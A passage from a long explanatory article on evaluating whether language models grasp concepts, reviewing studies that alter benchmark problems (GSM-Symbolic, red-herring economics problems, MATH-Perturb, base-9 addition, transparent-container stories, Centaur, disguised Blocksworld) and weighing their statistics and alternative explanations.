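|---|---|---|---|
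| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers, and adding irrelevant clauses lowered it by far the most. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Another problem included the current prices of some school supplies and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The question was how much the supplies cost now. The stronger o1-preview subtracted the 10% and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

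Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra clause often didn't help, although a few weaker models improved a lot. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the language models of the time could not reason logically and were imitating solution steps from their training data.

### Could the drops be chance?

A model that would get 88% of questions right in the long run will often get a few more or fewer than 88 right on a set of 100. If each question is an independent trial with probability p of success, the number of right answers out of N has a standard deviation of √(N × p × (1 − p)), which is about 3.2 for N = 100 and p = 0.88. Phi-3.5-mini's 88% on the originals is therefore compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 80% to 93%, which includes its 82.1% on the new versions.

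ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* applied this reasoning to all 25 models. Only four models' scores differed significantly between the original and new problems. Three did worse on the new ones, and Llama 3 8B did better.

Two of these four differences may be mistakes in the published table, possibly because someone copied a row. The table gives Gemma 7B and its instruction-trained version the same score (25.6%) and spread on the new problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also have identical scores and spreads on the new problems.

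Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a problem well enough to solve it should also solve it with any other names, so even small variation needs explaining. This seems right for names, which leave the arithmetic unchanged. But they also say, without having tested people, that people's answers would vary extremely little.

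The critics could also have missed real drops, because they had only total scores and had to treat the originals and the variants as unrelated sets of questions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models and used a method that allows for some problems being harder than others in every version. Eight of the 20 showed a significant change, before any correction for testing so many models at once.

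### Are the new numbers harder?

The ranges in the toy template leave out both the original total of 62 and the original answer of 14, so every new version has a larger total. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated how often a model would get all three sums in the problem right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the figure was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is not much smaller than the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the gap was only 0.8 points. Because these estimates come from a single template, they show that harder arithmetic could matter but don't establish how much it did.

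Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set. They measured each problem's number load by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, which roughly tracks how many digits the model has to handle:

number load = log₁₀(n₁) + log₁₀(n₂) + …

The original toy problem contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives a number load of 5.1. The version with 40, 25, 60 and 235 has a number load of 7.1. Across the set, the new problems contained larger numbers. After adjusting for number load, the change in score was no longer significant in four of the eight models. That doesn't prove that arithmetic caused the change, because adding a second possible cause also makes the estimate for the first less precise.

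Changing the style of the worked examples gave better clues to the causes of the drops. Phi-2's drop persisted when only the wording of the examples changed, but disappeared when they showed how to write a program, so the cause was probably arithmetic. Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples began by listing the given quantities, which suggests it was mixing up which number belonged to which thing. Gemma 2 9B and the mathematics model Mathstral had a significant drop only with the original style of prompt, and large numbers had little effect on them. Długosz and colleagues could explain these two models' drops only by patterns learned in training.

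Mirzadeh and colleagues also checked Gemma 2 9B's arithmetic. The equations it wrote were right 98.9% of the time on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. If a problem takes four equations and errors are independent, this difference would account for about 2 points of the 8-point drop in the model's score (0.989⁴ ≈ 0.957 and 0.983⁴ ≈ 0.934).

### Clauses that might be relevant

The ICLR Blogposts analysis found that the collapse in accuracy on problems with irrelevant clauses was significant for every model, and neither chance nor larger numbers can explain it. But some of the clauses may have been relevant. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and plans to donate three loaves and two muffins. The question is how much more the loaves cost than the muffins, and the intended answer is $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. A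 person might do the same, assuming the donation was mentioned for a reason.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests this explanation on GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models at the time. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their clauses, so Claude Opus wrote 945 new ones. The models' scores fell about as much as in the original study.

GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant, and passed only 117. For example, it passed a clause about four of the boys being siblings of some of the girls, which changes no count, but rejected one about an item being on sale for €12 last month, which leaves the solver with two prices to choose from. On the 117 clauses that passed, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no loss was distinguishable from zero.

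So ambiguity probably caused much of the original drop, at least for GPT-4o. But the filter could have removed fair questions as well as ambiguous ones. An irrelevant clause that is very tempting to use might also mislead GPT-5.5, which would then label it ambiguous. Claude Opus also judged the clauses and kept 36% of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12%. The losses were still indistinguishable from zero, but the two judges agreed poorly about individual clauses. Human judges would make the result more convincing.

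### Red herrings in an economics exam

Irrelevant information can still make newer models much less accurate when the problems are harder. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, covering subjects such as monopoly and labour supply. Each problem has one correct answer and a worked solution.

Akimitsu paired each problem with a version containing a red herring, a passage that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. A typical problem had 226 words and a typical red herring had 37. Both the original and the altered problem appeared with and without a request for a complete explanation, making four versions in all. The models answered each version five times, producing 45,402 usable responses. The problems appear in no public source in this form, and any memory of a similar problem should help equally with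 and without the red herring.

A separate model, Grok 4.3, compared the answers with the correct ones. When the prompt asked for an explanation, Grok also checked whether the reasoning matched the worked solution and whether the answer followed from the reasoning shown. Akimitsu calls the second property coherence. A second grading model agreed with Grok on 97.6% of a sample of 2,750 responses.

| Share of responses | Without red herring | With red herring |
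|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no explanation requested | 55.2% | 43.6% |
| Right answer, explanation requested | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Correct reasoning, explanation requested | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Coherent, explanation requested | 85.9% | 84.6% |

On average, the red herring lowered the share of right answers by 12.3 percentage points. It lowered the scores of 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points. Asking for an explanation raised scores by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce this effect. The red herring hardly affected coherence, so the models mostly wrote a complete argument that led to the wrong answer. Someone who checked only whether the answer fitted the argument would miss the mistake.

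Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection. The 17 models that reason by default fell 11.4 points, from 66.5% to 55.1%, and the five with no reasoning mode fell 13.9 points, from 44.3% to 30.4%. Chance could easily explain the difference between those losses. But as a share of their original scores, the reasoning models lost about 17% and the others about 31%, so reasoning may have given some protection. The two groups also differ in other ways, so turning reasoning on and off in the same model would be a better test.

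When the red herring was present, the reasoning models changed their answers slightly more often across the five attempts, while the models with no reasoning mode changed theirs slightly less often. Akimitsu describes the latter as settling on a single wrong answer. The decrease is tiny, about one fewer change of answer in every twelve sets of five attempts, and is based on five models.

The evidence for the paper title's claim about confidence is also weak. Akimitsu asked the models to rate each version's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.071). Rating a problem as easy also differs from being confident in a particular answer.

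The red herring lowered scores by 17.6 points on the problems that models rated easiest and by 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because, in 42% of the hardest-rated cases, the model never solved the problem even without the red herring, so its score could not fall.

The experiment had no version with a harmless passage of the same length, so the added length alone might explain some of the drop in performance. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data, but shares them with researchers on request. Others still need to check that the passages are irrelevant, since few of the clauses written for the GSM-Symbolic rerun turned out to be.

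### People and irrelevant facts

None of these experiments gave the altered problems to people, but studies of other tasks show that irrelevant details affect people too. In the problems about everyday events described earlier, replacing "coffee" with "stew" reversed most people's answers, although the correct answer stayed the same. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, note that many of the models' errors resemble well-known human biases, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes first. But they also cite evidence that old information disrupts the recall of newer updates much more in models than in people.

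But none of these studies measured how many people would subtract the five small kiwis, or how many points economics students would lose because of Akimitsu's red herrings. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether a loss of 12 points is unusual.

### Rewording questions to detect memorisation

Answer-preserving variants can also provide evidence of contamination. If a model has memorised a question, its score should fall when the wording changes but the knowledge required stays the same.

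Reddy and Karmakar's web search had shown that some MMLU questions were online, but not that any model had memorised them. In a second experiment, they took 100 other MMLU questions from six subjects and had GPT-4o reword each in two ways. The paraphrase used entirely different words. The indirect version described the main people or things instead of naming them, so a question about Napoleon might ask about the general who lost at Waterloo. Six models averaged 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

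The drop could have other causes. Having to work out that the general is Napoleon makes the question harder, even for someone who has never seen the original. GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may also have made some questions less clear. Its score rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 each lost more than 13.

Some of the figures are also doubtful. DeepSeek-R1 got 29.2% on the original four-option questions, barely better than guessing, so something probably went wrong in collecting its answers. The averages by model and by subject should match, because they cover the same answers and each subject had about 17 questions. But the original questions average 61.5% by model and 66.0% by subject, so the drop on the indirect versions is either 7.0 or 11.5 points.

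Reddy and Karmakar argue that scores dropped most in the subjects with the most contamination. Scores in law and ethics each fell by 19.8 points. But their evidence of contamination in law includes the rate for accounting, a different subject. Mathematics scores fell by only 5.1 points, although science and mathematics subjects had the highest rate of contamination overall. They also excluded the questions they had searched for on the web. Rewording those questions would be more informative, because it would show whether scores fall further on the ones with copies online.

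### Stable answers

If a fair variant changes a model's answers more often than chance would, the model depends on something irrelevant to the problem. It may still have the concept to some degree.

An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that a system has the concept than a changed answer is that it lacks it, because an unchanged answer can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was the model least affected by Akimitsu's red herrings, but its accuracy was only about average.

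If a system keeps giving the right answer when details of a problem change, that is evidence only against shortcuts that those changes would have disrupted. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a system using the shortcut "three doors and a goat, so swap" would still be right if the host's name or the colour of the doors changed. To expose the shortcut, a tester has to change how the host chooses which door to open, in a way that changes the right answer.

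## Changes that should alter the answer

An answer-changing variant looks almost the same as the original problem but changes the fact the concept captures, so the correct answer is different. For example, if the Monty Hall host reveals a goat by accident, the chance of winning by switching falls from 2/3 to 1/2.

This is a better test than renaming the host, because the shortcut and the concept lead to different answers. Wrong answers are also more informative. A model that still answers 2/3 is probably repeating the answer to the famous puzzle, whereas one that answers 3/5 has more likely miscalculated.

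Testers need to give both the original puzzle and the variant. A model trained on many trick questions could learn to answer 1/2 to any puzzle with three doors, in which case it would pass the variant and fail the original.

A tester can make such variants by altering one fact in a familiar problem, such as how the host came to open the door in the Monty Hall problem, or by altering a rule of a whole setting, such as the starting position in chess, which may change the answer to every problem in it. A single altered fact is easy to overlook. Testers usually announce a new rule, so the difficulty is in applying it instead of the familiar one.

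### Scoring matched pairs

Suppose a tester has 100 pairs of questions, and every question has two possible answers. In each pair, one answer is correct for the original question and the other is correct for the variant. The table shows made-up results for four systems.

| System | Originals right | Variants right | Both right | Only the original right | Failure on the variant after success on the original |
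|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 58 | 22 | 22 ÷ 80 = 27.5% |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 42 | 38 | 38 ÷ 80 = 47.5% |
| Gives the same answer to both questions | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 ÷ 80 = 100% |
| Guesses | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 ÷ 50 = 50% |

The third system always gives the same answer after the fact is altered, so it gets exactly one question right in every pair. Its average accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. But it never gets both questions in a pair right, while a guesser does on a quarter of the pairs.

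Models A and B have the same accuracy on originals and the same accuracy on variants. If success on one question were independent of success on the other, each model would get both right on 48 of the 100 pairs (0.8 × 0.6). Model A gets both right more often than that. It also gets both wrong on 18 pairs, so some pairs are probably hard for it. Model B falls below 48 because it often gets one question right and the other wrong, as a system does when it ignores the change.

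Someone who has the concept will still sometimes make mistakes, so the last column needs a baseline. If Model A fails 10% of renamed versions of the problems it has solved, then only about 17 points of its 27.5% need a further explanation. With only 80 solved originals, the 27.5% could also be off by about ten points either way by chance.

Some researchers combine the two accuracies into a single figure. For questions about cause and effect, *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (Hüyük, Xu and colleagues, 2024) derives measures that balance accuracy on what happened against accuracy on what would have happened otherwise. A single figure is convenient for training a model, but a tester who wants to know why a model fails should keep the counts separate.

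### Adding in base 9

The best-known study of changed rules is now mainly of historical interest. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues changed the conditions of 11 tasks that language models did well. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 and Google's PaLM 2.

One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 8 is written 10. To add 27 and 35, we first add 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three left over, so we write 3 and carry 1. Then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, so the answer is 63. The procedure is the same as in base 10, except that carrying starts at nine. A model that adds in base 10 instead will answer 62.

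A model might fail because it didn't take in the changed rule, even if it could have applied it. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a comprehension check for each task, a much simpler question whose answer also changes under the new rule. For base 9, the check asked for the next whole number. The number after 18 is 20 in base 9, so a model that answers 19 is still counting in base 10.

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy when the prompt asked it to think step by step.

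| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program prints | Positions in a list start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | North and south swap | 98.0% | 71.0% | 100% |
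| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Two cards must share a number and the third must differ | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |

Chess gives the clearest result. Normally, a knight on b1 can open by moving to c3. If the knights and bishops swap starting squares, that knight starts on c1 and can't legally move to c3. GPT-4 always correctly reported the new starting squares, but its judgments of whether openings were legal were hardly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

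In base 9, GPT-4's failures on the check could explain roughly 10 of the 60 points it lost. The weaker models' results are harder to interpret. Claude got only 0.9% of the base 9 sums right and passed only 47.5% of the checks, so it may often not have understood the rule.

GPT-4's scores track how familiar a base is better than how difficult it is. Wu and colleagues concede that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10, which might make them harder. But sums in base 8 should then be harder still, and GPT-4 scored 60.2% on those. It also scored 74.0% in base 16, compared with 56.5% in base 11. Bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text because programmers use them.

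Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly, but not entirely, on procedures tied to the usual conditions. GPT-4 beat guessing on most of the changed tasks, and models that did well under the usual rules tended to do well under the new ones.

A further experiment supports the more generous half of this conclusion. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's score rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and from 60.2% to 99.9% in base 8. There are 5,184 possible sums of two two-digit numbers in base 9, so GPT-4 can't have copied most of the answers from 16 examples. It could carry at nine but often didn't until the prompt included worked examples. Wu and colleagues stress the gap that remained, since GPT-4 scored 99.9% in base 10, also with 16 examples.

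All four models date from the first half of 2023. Their scores illustrate how a model can know a rule without using it, but they aren't a reliable description of current systems.

### Small edits to hard mathematics

Changing one fact in a problem usually means changing a few words. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) did this to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a benchmark drawn from American high-school competitions. Twelve doctoral students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each problem. The simple version has a new answer but can still be solved by the original method, so it counts as an answer-preserving variant in the broad sense. The hard version looks just as similar to the original problem, but the original method no longer works.

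In one of the original problems, ten people sit around a table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. What is the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways for them to be consecutive, so the answer is 1/12.

In the hard version, the three present in a specific order. The first must have sat next to the second, and the second next to the third. All three must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also be in the middle, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/12 × 1/3 = 1/36. In one attempt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoned that all three had to be sitting together and answered 1/12. When Huang and colleagues ran the problem 20 times, the model was right half the time, and about three of its ten mistakes were of this kind.

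All 18 models tested did worse on the hard versions. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of six models got right.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Points lost, original to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 14.3 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 27.6 |
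| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 26.5 |

The first three, which are reasoning models, lost about 15 points on the hard versions and almost nothing on the simple ones, so new numbers alone had little effect on their scores.

Models score lower on the hard versions for at least two reasons. Some models applied the old method without noticing that it no longer fitted, which Huang and colleagues call a new form of memorisation. The hard versions also require more advanced mathematics, which their writers were told to include, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) likewise notes that the changes make the problems more complex. Even a student who knew exactly when each method applies would therefore probably lose some points.

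To separate the causes, Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of them for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On about 56 problems, a fifth of the set, o1-mini solved an easier version but failed the hard one. If 40% of those failures came from reusing the old method, they would account for about half of its 15.8-point loss. This estimate is rough because a sample of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 20% to 60%.

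Another finding cannot be explained by the hard versions' greater difficulty. Showing a model the original problem and its solution sometimes made it worse at the hard version. The mathematics required is the same with or without the original in the prompt, so in those cases the resemblance between the two problems must have caused the extra errors. An equally useful control would be a set of unfamiliar problems as difficult as the hard versions. If o1-mini also scored 78% on those, resemblance would not explain most of its drop in score.

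Memory of particular problems probably isn't the main cause of the loss. Developers often train models on MATH's published training set, and 164 of the 279 originals came from it. But the three reasoning models lost between 13 and 17 points whether the original came from the training set or the test set. They seem to have used a method on problems it didn't fit, rather than repeating a stored answer.

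### Jam in a transparent container

The psychologist Tomer Ullman's altered stories change a single fact about what a character can see. In one, Anna finds a container of ice cream labeled "jam", reads the label and is delighted. The answer to "What does she love eating?" is jam if she can't see inside the container, and ice cream if the container is transparent.

GPT-4 did well on the standard version but got only about 20% of the transparent ones right. Guessing between the two options would score 50%, so it was following the label. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tried to find the step that went wrong by stating one missing inference at a time and measuring how much each helped. It used 14 stories, with 20 attempts at each.

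| Change to the transparent-container story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| The story adds that anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
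| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | – | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Keller and Eisenmann attribute the failures to models' lack of visual experience, which would make it hard for them to infer that people can see into a transparent bag. The table doesn't fit this well, because telling GPT-4 that anyone can see inside made no difference. It needed to be told that Anna had looked and recognised the contents.

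The last two rows test other explanations for the jump to 90%. One is that the extra sentence puts more words between the label and the question, but a sentence of the same length about recognising the label raised the score only to 27%. The other is that the extra sentence mentions Anna's mental state, but so does "visualises", and GPT-4 scored just above chance with that wording.

Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching the stories to familiar ones, since their additions didn't make the stories more like the standard version. That seems right, but the addition that helped GPT-4 comes close to supplying the answer. As Pi and colleagues acknowledge, understanding other minds arguably includes working out that someone who looks at ice cream through clear plastic will know it is ice cream. GPT-4 could use Anna's knowledge once the story stated it, but it rarely worked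 out that she had it. In the terms used earlier, it had the concept of belief over a range that included knowledge stated in the story but not knowledge gained by looking.

They used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the first half of 2023. Song and colleagues review later work and report that GPT-4o and o1-mini solve many of the standard tests but still fail after small changes. Those models are also old now. The clearest evidence on newer systems comes from the golden-sheep puzzle described earlier, which misled only some of the models tested in 2026.

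### Replacing the right option

In a multiple-choice exam, a tester can change the correct answer without changing the question. Suppose the right diagnosis is option C, and the tester replaces it with "none of the other answers", which is now correct. Someone who knows the medicine will still reject the other options. A model that has only learned which diagnosis usually goes with which symptoms may instead choose the option closest to the missing diagnosis.

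But the new option can also be a cue. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, mention reading tests in which "All above choices are correct" is often the right answer. Models trained on such tests developed a strong bias towards choosing it, even where it was wrong. A model could have a similar habit of choosing or avoiding "none of the other answers", and its score would then reflect how exam writers use the phrase. To control for this, the tester should replace a wrong answer with the same option in other questions, so that the original answer is still correct.

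### Centaur and the letter J

Liu and Ding's paper is mainly about a dispute over Centaur, a language model built to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Its developers, led by Marcel Binz, trained it on more than ten million decisions by over 60,000 participants in 160 experiments, according to Helmholtz Munich's *AI that thinks like us and could help explain how we think*. For participants outside its training data, Centaur predicted choices better than models psychologists had built for the individual tasks. The developers suggested that a single model might capture much of human cognition.

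*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) was an early challenge to Centaur. Xie and Zhu removed crucial information about the tasks, and Centaur still predicted choices much better than the psychologists' models. Liu and Ding argued that Centaur might have inferred the missing instructions from the rest of the text, so they also gave it instructions that contradicted the task.

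Centaur normally receives instructions for a task, such as learning which trees grow best in which garden, followed by a record of each trial. The record gives the tree, the key the participant pressed, and the points earned. Liu and Ding altered this text in three ways for four tasks on which Centaur had done especially well.

- **No instructions:** only the record remained.
- **Choices only:** only the sequence of keys remained.
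- **Misleading instructions:** the record remained, but the new instructions told the model always to output J when a choice was due, whatever else the text contained.

Centaur's score depended on how well it predicted the participants' key presses. If it gives probability p to the key a participant pressed, the penalty for that trial is −ln p. The penalty is 0.22 when p = 0.8 and 0.69 for an even guess between two keys. If Centaur followed the misleading instructions and put 99% on J, the penalty would be 4.6 on every trial in which the participant pressed the other key, which would ruin its score.

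Centaur's score got worse in all three conditions. Without instructions, or with misleading ones, it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks and the language model it was built from on two. Given only the choices, it still beat the psychologists' models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their choices.

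Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* changed some details of the test. It describes the new instruction as "Please choose option A" and reports that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. The actual instruction was about the letter J, and the score measured agreement with participants' choices, whether or not they had chosen well.

The results show that Centaur can predict many choices without the proper instructions. Whether they also show that it fails to understand instructions depends on the right response to the altered text, which Liu and Ding assume is J. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur's only task is to continue a story about someone taking part in an experiment. In this story, the participant is told to press J every time but often presses something else across the trials.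 A reader who fully understood the instruction would expect the participant to keep disobeying it.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) likewise points out that the misleading condition removes no information. The record of trees, keys and points is still there, and it describes the task quite well without any instructions. For the same reason, it was optimistic to expect Centaur to drop to chance when the instructions were missing.

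Two experiments would test the claim better. The first would look only at Centaur's prediction for the opening trial, before the participant could have disobeyed the instructions. The second would give real people new instructions, such as to lose as many points as possible, and check whether Centaur's predictions change as their choices do. This would be a proper answer-changing variant, because people's choices would determine the new correct answer.

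Centaur's developers had not replied to Live Science's questions by publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that the wider project still stands, because Liu and Ding tested four tasks and Centaur did best with its proper instructions. He also thought Liu and Ding had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Ding says he doesn't deny Centaur's value but wants to distinguish performing well from performing well for the right reasons.

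The developers' best evidence is that Centaur also predicted choices in situations it wasn't trained on. Liu and Ding don't address this evidence. But people's habits of repeating or alternating choices may carry over to new experiments, so this evidence alone can't rule out a shortcut.

Other critics have challenged the comparison with people more directly. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues, as Block did with his lookup table, that a system whose outputs match people's may produce them by a quite different process.

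### Other reasons for failing a variant

A variant may be harder than its original, as many MATH-Perturb problems are. The wrong answers can help show whether that is why a model failed. Extra difficulty should produce varied mistakes, while a shortcut should keep producing the original answer. In base-9 addition, a tester could count how many of the wrong sums would be right in base 10. This works less well when there are only two options, because every mistake is then the original answer.

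A model might also treat the change as a mistake. If someone types a famous puzzle with one odd detail, they may have misremembered it, and answering the puzzle they meant is often helpful. This can't explain the failures in the SET game, because the model was told explicitly that the game was not the original and had a tweaked rule. It could explain some failures on problems where nothing marks the change as deliberate.

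A tester can check this by adding a sentence that says the wording is intentional. If the failures disappear, the model could handle the altered fact and had been correcting it or skimming over it. The tester should also add the sentence to the originals, so that the paired scores show whether the model is treating it as a hint to avoid the famous answer. A model that does this will improve on the variants and start failing the originals.

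People also fail some of these variants. Pi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Strachan and colleagues in which human participants did fairly poorly with the transparent container. This may be partly because the story mentions that Anna reads the label, which would be an odd detail to include if she could see the ice cream. When careful readers disagree about the answer, the pair is a poor test for both people and AI systems.

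Wu and colleagues suspect that people under time pressure would also do worse when the rules change, but could adapt if they had time to think and revise. This is plausible for adding in base 9, since anyone who can carry at ten can learn to carry at nine, but they offer it only as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving people the same pairs of problems with and without a time limit, and counting how often those who solved the original failed the variant.

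## Using a concept in an unfamiliar setting

Someone who understands why the Monty Hall host's choice matters should also be wary of a drug company that publishes only its successful trials, because in both cases somebody chose which evidence to reveal. Researchers use the term "transfer" for applying a concept correctly in a setting unlike those where one learned it.

In near transfer, the new setting shares most of its surface features with familiar ones. A game show with five doors is an example. In far transfer, such as to the drug trials, the new setting shares little with familiar ones except the structure that the concept captures. Near and far transfer differ only in degree. Far transfer is better evidence that a system has the concept, because the shortcut "three doors and a goat, so swap" can't be applied to drug trials.

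To test far transfer, a tester needs a setting unfamiliar to the model. This is hard to guarantee when developers train models on much of the world's public text and keep the exact contents private. Testers can rarely list everything a model was trained on, unless it is a small model trained from scratch on a single domain. A setting can also be new to people but familiar to a model. Most schoolchildren have to solve a puzzle about Welsh grammar by working out the rules from examples, but, as *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) points out, GPT-5 can already translate Welsh.

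Testers can get around this by disguising a known problem, inventing a new system of rules, or asking questions that nobody has answered.

### Blocks under other names

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a robot rearranges blocks into a given stack. *AlgoPilot* (2026) lists its four actions: pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it from another block. The robot can only take a block that has nothing on top of it. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues created a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, in which the actions and facts have unrelated names but the model still receives all the rules.

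Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The disguised plan below uses one of the sets of names listed in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026).

| Step | Ordinary plan | Disguised plan | What the step achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | Nothing is on top of A |
| 2 | Put down C | Succumb C | The robot's hand is empty |
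| 3 | Pick up A | Attack A | The robot holds A |
| 4 | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B | A is on B |

Both versions depend on the concept that an action requires certain facts to hold and changes which facts hold afterwards. Starting with "attack A" fails because C is in the way, even though the goal is about A. Anyone who reads the ordinary version can picture this. In the disguised version, "C is on A" becomes "C craves A", so the solver has to reach the same conclusion from the stated rules.

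Some early language models couldn't solve any disguised tasks. *When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) takes this failure as a sign that models match surface patterns and don't reason through a problem's structure.

Newer results make that hard to maintain. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains, and replaced every name with a random string. Their Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most 5 in an older benchmark. The models worked without tools, and a program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each solver completed.

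| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a planning program | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The planning program ignores what names mean, so the disguise can't affect it. The newest model on the list nearly matched it on the disguised tasks.

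Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that, despite the random strings, it often recognised four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure. Its training on similar problems may have helped it there. But its total fell by only seven both on those four domains, from 104 to 97, and on the four it never named, from 141 to 134. Recognition therefore can't explain much of its success, unless it recognised domains without writing that it had.

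The disguise can also make a task harder in ways unrelated to the concept. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its length limit, so it may have failed some of them for that reason. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) reports that models' scores fell by 40 to 49% on average when logic questions were disguised. In one of these disguises, Venus, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn stand for the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, so the solver has to decode the question before answering it.

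The types of mistakes a system makes can help show how much such demands matter. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gradually renamed the words that describe facts in Blocksworld, while leaving the best plans unchanged. The language model they tested produced valid plans 67.5% of the time with no words renamed and 40.0% of the time with all of them renamed. It never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions, which may just be slips with unfamiliar words, and more actions whose conditions didn't hold, which is closer to a failure of the concept.

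### Turkish with its vowels moved

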